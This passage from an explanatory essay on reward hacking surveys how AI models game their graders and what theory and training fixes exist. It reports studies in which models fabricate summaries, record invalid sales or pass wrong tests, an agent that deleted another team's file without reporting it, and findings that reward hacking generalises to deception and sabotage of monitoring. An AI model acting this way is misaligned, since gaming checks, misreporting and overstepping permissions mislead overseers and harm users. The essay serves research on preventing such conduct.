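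If both figures are shares of the same tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61% while the model became much better at the work. A developer that looked only at the total would have concluded that the safeguards made the model worse.

Patches also take little work. Qwen's blocking rule only checks commands for two kinds of text, and the team could add it without redesigning the reward or predicting everything a model might try. By watching what models actually do, a developer learns which loopholes matter, including some that its engineers would not have thought of. The developer can then test the patch immediately by running the model on the same tasks, whereas a league may wait a season to learn whether a new rule works.

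A patch removes the reward for some shortcuts but leaves others. After the Qwen team had cleaned up its tasks, one of its models still searched the project's history in 21% of attempts, but those attempts succeeded 57% of the time, slightly below the 60% average. The model retrieved a ready-made solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those succeeded. This suggests that searching the history no longer improved the model's chances of success, while retrieving solutions still did. However, these are correlations, and a model may search the history mainly when a task is hard. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable. Its experiments support this conclusion but don't prove it.

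### How often finished models game their instructions

A developer's audits cover its own training tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead tested finished models from several companies in eight settings, most of them unrelated to fixing software.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link more often with friendly customers than with hostile ones |
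| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard coding problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader will reward |
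| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

In the sales setting, the model is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and has one valid sale, worth about $30,000. It can reach the quota only by breaking a rule, such as claiming a colleague's sale or recording one the customer has not confirmed. In the data-entry setting, the scoring program checks only that each summary is between 200 and 500 characters. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

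Grok 4 gamed the settings most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Four pairs of openly available models were also compared before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The later model gamed more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in those with it. Part of the increase reflects skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it. Models also gamed slightly more when they had a larger reasoning budget, though the effect varied between settings.

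The researchers tried two remedies that need no further training. One gave the model an honest alternative to gaming the task, such as skipping it if the model could not do it. In data entry, this cut gaming to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model, but it worked less well on the coding problems. These results partly agree with *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, which found that three frontier models playing chess and tic-tac-toe cheated less when they had a viable alternative.

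The other remedy was to tell the model not to use the exploit under study. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low, and almost eliminated it in sales. But users could seldom write such an instruction, because they would have to know the exploit beforehand. General requests seem to do much less. In 2025 results from the evaluator METR, which Rogero reproduces, hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended.

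### Current rates

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of newer models, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and averages the results over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
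| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test, gives the rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that cheated when it had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

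The spread in cheating rates shows that frequent cheating is not inevitable. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not have patched those tasks, and their models' low rates suggest restraint that extends beyond known exploits. That restraint could come from better-patched training tasks, from other differences in training, or from models behaving well because they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues occasionally saw models remark that they might be in an evaluation. The developer alone does not explain the rates, since a third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

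An average cheating rate also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in one scenario or spread across many, which matters most for patching. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Its developer could probably fix that with a single patch, but a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario would have the same average and be much harder to repair.

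Results on one test are a poor guide to results on another. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming tasks. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts, according to Rogero. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Anthropic may have improved its models in between, but Cursor's tasks may also have offered more answers to copy.

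### When learned gaming spreads to other conduct

A patch stops a model from using an exploit but does not necessarily undo what the model learned by using it. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Rogero's summary, models that had learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversation, but it persisted in more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in casual conversation would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

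*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a separate experiment that compared training runs in which a model learned to hack with runs in which it never did. Misalignment rose clearly around the time the hacking began, and the other runs showed no such rise. This suggests that hacking caused the misalignment, though the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. It is also a reason to close loopholes before training rather than repair them afterwards, since a model that never finds an exploit has no hacking to generalise from.

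Training can also strengthen a model's general tendency to pursue a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained copies of the model to hold particular beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then gave them tasks in which the two conflicted. According to Rogero, the model tended to follow the grader, and did so more as its original training progressed. Patches remove particular ways of gaming a grader, but a model with this tendency might look for others.

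Gaming can also spread between models without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the checker had accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

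The cheating also carried over to new problems. Given an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. A developer that trains or runs agents in teams would therefore have to close the loophole and also remove the cheat from the shared record.

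## What can be proved about objectives that cannot be gamed

Developers could stop patching their tests if they could write an objective that no agent can game. Computer scientists and economists have worked out when such an objective can exist, and the conditions are at least as strict as those for a draft lottery that teams cannot game.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with the proxy that the agent optimises. The two are hackable if some change in the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. If no such change exists, they are unhackable, and an agent that raises its expected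 proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on the proxy gains at least one point in those two rooms and loses at most one point for the kitchen. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much to the owner.

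Ignoring differences in value can be just as risky. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the owner counts clean rooms. This is safe because any two rooms together are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

### Why almost no proxy survives mixed policies

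So far the robot has always either cleaned a room or left it. If it can also act at random, even the safe proxies fail. For the owner who values all three rooms equally but rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans the kitchen is worth twice as much as one that cleans only the attic, half the time. But the first robot scores 0, while the second has an expected score of 0.5.

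Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

The smallest case has one situation and two actions. Suppose a boat can race, worth 10 points to the designer, or circle, worth nothing, and let p be its probability of racing. Under any reward function, the expected reward is:

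**reward for circling + p × (reward for racing − reward for circling)**

This is a straight line in p. The true reward rises with p, and a proxy can only rise, stay flat or fall. A proxy that rises ranks every policy correctly and is equivalent to the true reward, while a flat one is trivial. If the proxy falls, as it would with 10 points for racing and 12 for circling, every improvement in the score makes the result worse.

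An example with three actions shows how strict the theorem's requirement is. Suppose fully repairing a software bug is worth 10, partially repairing it is worth 6 and not repairing it is worth 0, and the developer uses a pass/fail test that only a full repair passes.

| Policy | True value | Expected test score |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair fully | 10 | 1 |
| Always repair partly | 6 | 0 |
| Repair fully 30% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 3 | 0.3 |
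| Always do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The gamble in the third row scores higher than a reliable partial repair but is worth half as much. If the partial repair scored 0.5, a gamble with a 55% chance of a full repair would still score higher and be worth less. Only a score of exactly 0.6 removes every such reversal, and the test then ranks all policies as the true reward does.

The general proof relies on the fact that expected reward depends linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This holds for any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction, so considering only policies that are nearly the best, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't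 help.

### What changes when the set of policies is finite

An agent that must choose from a finite list of policies cannot make arbitrarily small changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. The ranking of policies must change at some point, and two policies have to tie before they can swap places. At the first tie, the changed reward treats some unequal policies as equal but does not reverse the order of any. The pass/fail test is a proxy of this kind if the agent cannot gamble, since it treats a partial repair and no repair as equal but never ranks a worse result higher.

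*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the published theorem needs a small correction, because it fails when the policies differ along only one line. If the boat can only race or circle, for example, a tie between the two makes the reward trivial, so the developer needs at least three suitably different policies.

The theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and the proxy a developer writes may not be safe. A safe proxy must not reverse the true objective's ranking of any two policies on the list, and the list can be very long. With three actions in each of ten situations, there are 59,049 policies even without randomness. Language models choose their words by sampling from probabilities, which training adjusts in small steps, so the result for random policies seems to fit them better, although no network can represent every possible policy.

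### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had already studied a related problem in the workplace. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

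Suppose a teacher divides a 40-hour week between exam practice and open discussion. Pupils need both, so let the benefit be proportional to the product of the hours spent on each. The teacher prefers an even split, but moves two hours from discussion to practice for each dollar of bonus paid per hour of practice.

| Bonus per hour of practice | Hours of practice | Hours of discussion | Benefit to pupils, compared with the best split |
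|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| $2 | 24 | 16 | 96% |
| $5 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| $10 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Hours of exam practice rise with every increase in the bonus, so a school that looks only at test results could easily think the scheme is working.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model the effect is more abrupt. The agent will work a certain amount for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the employer divides that work between the tasks. If the employer then offers a bonus for one task, however small, the agent puts all their effort into that task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays only a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the other task well. This may explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder could earn it by taking less care over details that the contract cannot specify.

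The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If practising basic skills makes discussion easier to teach, a bonus for practice can improve both. The result also depends on the agent doing some useful work without a bonus, as most teachers would.

When an employer can't reward a task directly, it can limit what else the worker can do. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that a firm will restrict personal business at work more tightly for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. An employer can also separate the tasks, giving the measurable ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

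*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) applies a similar model to a firm that uses an AI agent. The owner decides how much computing capacity the agent gets but cannot control how the agent splits it between useful work and a task that only raises its proxy score.

### The finite-evaluation model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the multitask approach to argue that reward hacking is a structural result of evaluation and not a correctable bug. They start from five assumptions, which they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

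- The quality of the work has at least two parts.
- The evaluation covers fewer parts than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the parts.
- The number of parts grows with the number of pairs of tools the agent can combine.

They also assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the agent acts as if it gave each part this weight:

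**λ × (weight in the score) + (1 − λ) × (true value to the designer)**

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the designer's actual aims, drives the agent. The first term is zero for a part that the evaluation leaves out.

Their first proposition is that every unscored part gets less effort than the designer would want, and that total quality is lower than the same effort could have produced. The proof is sound given this formula. It counts an unscored part at only a fraction 1 − λ of its true value and every scored part at a larger fraction, so effort moves towards the scored parts.

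Suppose a coding agent's work should be correct, readable and secure, and these three parts are equally valuable. We assume that λ is one half, that quality grows with the square root of effort, and that the score weights each part it covers at its true value unless the table states otherwise.

| What the developer scores | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Effort on security | Total quality, compared with the best |
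|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Correctness | 67% | 17% | 17% | 94% |
| Correctness and readability | 44% | 44% | 11% | 96% |
| The same, with readability at three times its value | 19% | 76% | 5% | 88% |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

### Whether a patch moves gaming elsewhere

In their introduction, Wang and Huang compare patching rewards to whack-a-mole, since each fix tends to lead to gaming in some part of the work that nobody was monitoring. They present this as an observed pattern, not a proposition, but a version of it follows from the model. When total effort is fixed, giving one part more weight takes effort from all the others. In the table, effort on security falls from 17% to 11% when the developer starts to score readability.

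The patch still helps, raising total quality from 94% to 96%. It does harm only if the developer gives readability far too much weight. The model therefore supports the claim that patches shift neglect to whatever remains unscored, but not the stronger claim that patching is futile.

The model also doesn't cover much of the gaming that developers have reported. An agent in the model can raise its score only by doing more real work on the scored parts, but an AI system that copies a published bug fix gets the score without doing the work. Blocking the copying doesn't have to divert effort from anything useful, which is consistent with the Qwen team's finding that its safeguards nearly eliminated hacking while honest solutions became much more common.

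### How far the conclusion rests on the assumptions

A single score can reward every part of the work correctly. If a developer could add up correctness, readability and security at their true values and reward the total, the agent would divide its effort perfectly among the three, even though the evaluation has only one dimension. Wang and Huang attribute the distortion to an evaluation with fewer dimensions than the work, but it comes from their further assumption that the score gives some parts no weight. That assumption is usually true, since nobody can write down everything that matters about a piece of software, but it concerns what developers can measure and doesn't follow from having only one score.

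The formula also produces no distortion when the developer scores nothing, because the agent then relies entirely on the aims it shares with the designer. This matters for the second proposition, which concerns agents with many tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a part to evaluate, ten tools give 55 parts and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can check five parts per tool covers 91% of the parts with ten tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless the amount of evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. They then cite their first proposition to conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit, but that proposition doesn't show that lower coverage always means more distortion.

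The table applies the same formula, with λ at one half and all parts equally valuable. In the fourth column, each scored part's weight equals its true value. In the last column, the developer gives the scored parts more weight as coverage falls, so that their total weight always equals the total value of the work.

| Tools | Parts of quality | Parts scored | Quality lost if the weights stay the same | Quality lost if the weights rise |
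|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 4% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 80% |

If the weights stay the same, the loss grows and then shrinks, because the scored parts become too small a share of the work to draw much effort. If the weights rise, the loss becomes severe, as Wang and Huang predict. The five assumptions do not determine which case applies.

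Their method for predicting the direction of the distortion has a similar flaw. They state that a scored part gets too much effort if the score values it above its true value. But effort depends on how a part's weight compares with the others. If the score valued correctness at 1.2 times its true value and readability at three times, correctness would get only 22% of the effort instead of the ideal third.

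Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent above some level of capability would gain by making its work harder to evaluate. Their argument for this is only partial and requires assumptions beyond the original five.

### The draft theorem and the reward theorem

Banchio and Munro's theorem about drafts and the theorem about rewards have much in common.

| | Draft lottery | Reward for an AI agent |
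|---|---|---|
| What makes the set of situations rich enough | For any two neighbouring places, a team already out of the playoff race may play a game that decides between them | The agent can mix its actions in any proportion |
| What survives | Equal odds, or better odds for better teams | A constant reward, or one that ranks every policy as the true reward does |
| Using different information | Results from before a team's elimination, or from other seasons | Scores for things the proxy leaves out |
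| Restricting the participant | Rules on resting stars and protecting traded picks | A finite set of policies, or only policies close to a trusted one |

In both cases the designer wants a rule that never rewards a step in the wrong direction. If enough steps are possible, each one forces the designer to remove some difference in what the rule rewards. The result can be an equal lottery, which doesn't direct help to the weakest team, or a constant reward, which doesn't direct an agent to any behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage similarly gives the worker no financial reason to prefer one task to another.

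A draft lottery that gives clubs no incentive either way is less of a problem for a league than a constant reward is for an AI developer. Clubs already want to win games and reach the playoffs, so the draft only has to avoid undermining that motive. Teachers on a fixed wage likewise care about their pupils. But a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from differences in reward, so it learns nothing if every attempt earns the same.

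Under the reward theorem, a developer who can state the true objective exactly, or at least rank all policies correctly, has an unhackable reward. A league that relies on final standings has no such option under the draft theorem, however well it knows its own aims, because the teams influence the standings. Extra information guarantees the developer an unhackable reward over all policies only if it makes the ranking exactly right. Information that falls short of that may still make gaming rarer or less harmful.

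The draft theorem comes closer than the reward theorem to predicting behaviour, because it identifies a specific team with a reason to lose a specific game. The reward theorem shows only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may never move an agent from the better policy to the worse one.

### How often and how badly

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. All nine proxies were probably hackable under the strict definition, so a developer could not have used that label to predict which five would lead to hacking.

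One reason is that the definition treats all reversals alike. A proxy that rewards only washing dishes ranks a policy that solves climate change below one that washes an extra plate. That makes the proxy hackable, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover the climate policy in training. A reversal of a thousandth of a point also counts as much as a disastrous one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict", and Skalse and colleagues accept that it is.

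Researchers have begun to prove results that take the size of a reversal into account. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for agents planning with a learned, possibly inaccurate model of their environment. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the designer tolerates reversals worth up to one point in total. If the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point, the agent can safely plan about 11 steps ahead. If they can be wrong by up to four percentage points, the limit falls to six.

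Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work with a weaker definition of hacking for rewards. It requires the agent to do worse, by the true reward, than a reference policy that the developer already has. They assume a known correlation r between the proxy and the true reward when the agent follows the reference policy. If the new policy raises the proxy by x, its gain in true reward is at least:

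**r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(D − x²)**

Here D measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.5, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.1 when D is 0.5. If D is 1.25 for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.2 and no longer rules out hacking.

The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that the reference policy would never do. If the agent uses an exploit that the reference policy never tries, even by accident, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true result can be, however high the correlation is.

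## Redesigning the objective or the training of an AI agent

A developer who cannot specify the true objective exactly can still rule out some mistakes completely. The clearest case is a bonus for progress, which developers add because an agent that gets no reward until it reaches a goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned the reward again during the part of each lap when it was heading towards the goal.

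Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus without this flaw. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. For every step, the agent then receives:

**γ × (potential of the new state) − (potential of the old state)**

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that is kept for each step the agent waits. The method is called potential-based shaping.

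Suppose an agent can go from state A to B to C and back to A, the states have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and γ is 0.9. A simple bonus adds 3 to the reward for each step forward and subtracts nothing for the step back to A.

| Step | Simple bonus | After discounting | Potential-based bonus | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 2.16 |
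| C to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | −4.86 |
| Whole loop | | 5.7 | | 0 |

An agent that repeated this loop forever would collect about 21 in simple bonuses, which could easily outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Its potential-based bonuses would total zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps can still earn a bonus, as the first two do here.

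The same thing happens on any route, because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, with the same discount. Only the potentials of the starting and final states remain, and the designer sets the final one to zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

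A shaped reward ranks all policies as the task reward does, so it meets even the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards that no agent can game. But this guarantees only that the shaping bonus adds no new way to game the task reward. If a developer kept the points for targets in CoastRunners as the task reward, the agent would still have a reason to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly.

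Developers also have to use the exact formula. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests rewards that a language model wrote, and acknowledges that they lack this guarantee because they do not follow the formula. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route is best.

### Why a shaped agent may still fail to learn

Shaping preserves the best policy but does not ensure that the agent finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* with an agent that had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single opening, either in a wall or in a line of lava. Stepping into lava ended the attempt with no reward. The table gives results for agents that could see a seven-by-seven area, with ten training runs for each combination.

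| Bonus during training | Runs that never learned, wall | Runs that never learned, lava | Final success, lava | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 76% | 22.5% |
| Simple, by straight-line distance | 10 | 10 | 0% | 7.7% |
| Potential-based, by straight-line distance | 0 | 3 | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential-based, by shortest open path | 0 | 0 | 93% | 28.9% |

None of the 20 agents with the simple bonus learned the task, and they looped in almost every attempt. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares gave about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal gave less than 1. When the bonus used the same distances in potential-based form, 17 of 20 agents learned the task.

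The straight-line potential still did no better than no bonus, and it more than doubled early deaths. The cancelling rule requires a potential of zero wherever an attempt ends, including in lava, and every other square had a negative potential. Halfway along the route, a step into lava therefore earned about 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses over a whole attempt add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, but an agent early in training has not yet learned that.

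When the agents could see only a five-by-five area, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops at the wall and never learned, even though the theorem removed the reason to loop. All ten runs without a bonus succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small reward the formula gives even when the agent stands still, so they shifted the potential to make that reward negative. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

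### Treating the written reward as evidence

Reward shaping assumes that the task reward is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017 with inverse reward design, which Liu and colleagues describe as inferring the intended objective from the written reward and the setting in which the agent trained.

Suppose a boat's designer had seen only tracks without a lagoon, where boats that raced well also hit the targets. On a new track with a lagoon, the written reward could mean either that the designer wants the boat to hit targets or that the designer wants it to race. Suppose also that racing is worth 10 in both cases, while circling in the lagoon is worth 12 if the designer wants targets hit and nothing if the designer wants the boat to race. If the agent considers the two equally likely, circling has an expected value of 6, so the agent races. It would circle only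 if it were more than 83% sure that the designer wanted targets hit.

The protection depends on which interpretations the agent considers and the probability it assigns to each. If none of them matches the real aim, the agent can become confident in the wrong goal. A designer has to supply the interpretations, or a way to generate them, and can make mistakes in doing so, just as in writing a reward.

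In an assistance game, a human and an AI agent receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. According to Liu and colleagues, this removes the incentive to deceive, because the agent does well only if the human gets what they really want. An agent that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn about the goal from being corrected.

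Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that computing the best strategy in these games is generally intractable, because the robot must plan while uncertain about the goal. They found that a robot can exactly solve a class of these games in which the person's first action reveals the goal.

Suppose a person is building one of two structures that need the same red and blue blocks. Starting with either color is equally efficient, so a robot that infers the goal only from the efficiency of each action learns nothing from the first block. But if the robot interprets the person's actions as chosen to distinguish the goals, red first can mean one structure and blue first the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrated their method on a simple block-building task.

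*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers a different guarantee, for assistance games in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly. Its algorithms are efficient, and the guarantee compares the pair's total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have achieved in hindsight. Both the human and the assistant have to follow the algorithms, which is demanding for the human.

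*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. The assistant in these games is uncertain about a person's utility function but assumes that the person has one. A person's wishes may be inconsistent, and an AI system that changes the person's circumstances may make its earlier estimate of those wishes useless. This problem seems minor for a robot stacking blocks but serious for an assistant that advises someone for years.

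### Training against the worst plausible objective

Liu and colleagues also train an agent to maximise their lower bound on the true gain from a correlated proxy. The aim is to find the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward.

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a policy that stayed close to the reference policy had a guaranteed true gain of 0.1. A second policy, with twice the proxy gain and ten times the departure from the reference policy, could lose 0.4 in true reward. Training on the proxy alone would favour the second policy, but this method favours the first.

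In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results from five simulated settings, each of which used a flawed proxy for the true reward. In traffic control, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward was based on commuting time. In pandemic policy, the proxy left out political costs. In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion. The other two settings were blood-glucose control and a robot that waters tomatoes.

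Liu and colleagues compared the new method with an earlier one that optimises the proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. The new method achieved better worst-case rewards, which is unsurprising because it trains for that score, but its true rewards were only competitive. In a better test, covering traffic and the pandemic, they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. The new method had the highest average reward and the least variation across a wide range of levels.

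They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between vehicles. This version did best when the assumption held, but did less well when the true reward depended on a feature that was absent in training. Developers can also use it to see which features the policy is most vulnerable to, which can help them revise the proxy.

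In practice, a developer would struggle to choose the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that no principled method for choosing it exists. If the developer overestimates the correlation, the true reward can fall below the supposed guarantee.

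When calculating worst-case rewards, Liu and colleagues excluded attempts that contained actions the reference policy never takes. The bound does not cover these actions, and the researchers reported separately how common they were. A new exploit could easily involve such actions. Better training of the network that detects unfamiliar behaviour made these actions much rarer, including under the earlier method.

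### Adding a constraint to the reward

Constrained training gives the agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep low. Osei (2026) tested a simple form in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts a covered square as clean. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

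One agent trained on the sensor's readings alone. For the other, Osei subtracted two points each time it covered dirt or ended an attempt still carrying some.

| | Sensor only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that the sensor counted as clean | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered, out of four units | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor score could not distinguish the two agents, although one had delivered nothing. In this grid, each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed with the robot. If each of the last two outcomes costs one point, then:

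**rise in the sensor's count = dirt delivered + cost**

Osei reports 3 = 2 + 1 for the second agent, so this agent had picked up one unit without delivering it, although Osei describes its policy as free of such behaviour. The first agent's figures do not quite agree either, because a score of 23 means that three dirty squares had come to look clean, but the accounting lists only two.

The equation also guarantees that if training could strictly limit the cost to one point, the robot would deliver at least as much dirt as the rise in the sensor's count, minus one. Osei did not test a strict limit, and the fixed penalty only discourages covering.

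The experiment cannot show how much the penalty contributed, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents used the same single layout.

The guarantee also assumes that the designer can measure the cost, which is the hardest part of the problem. Measuring it requires knowing every way to fool the sensor and detecting each one. A designer who can do that can subtract the cost from the rise in the sensor's count and get the true reward exactly. In a less tidy environment, such a constraint works like an ordinary patch, because it penalises only the exploits the designer has listed.

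### Principles and rubrics applied by a judge model

No simple automated test can grade open-ended work such as an essay, but developers can describe good work in writing and have another model judge the answers. The description may be a set of broad principles, such as being honest about uncertainty, or a rubric that lists specific criteria and gives each a weight. This choice resembles the one between standards and rules in sport. With a rubric, the judge usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

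Having a judge score the agent's work changes what the developer rewards and can cover qualities that a pass/fail test misses. A judge can also withhold credit for cheating, as the AI grader did in Xiaomi's training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list detailed rubrics among the existing remedies for reward hacking, citing work from 2025. But the method isn't guaranteed to prevent reward hacking, because the judge's score is still a proxy for what the developer wants.

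*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and noise. Known biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and self-praise. Suppose a plain answer deserves 7 and a weaker one deserves 6, but the weaker one contains self-praise, for which the judge adds 2 points. The judge scores them 7 and 8, so training reinforces the self-praise. If the judge had added 2 points to every answer, the ranking would have stayed correct.

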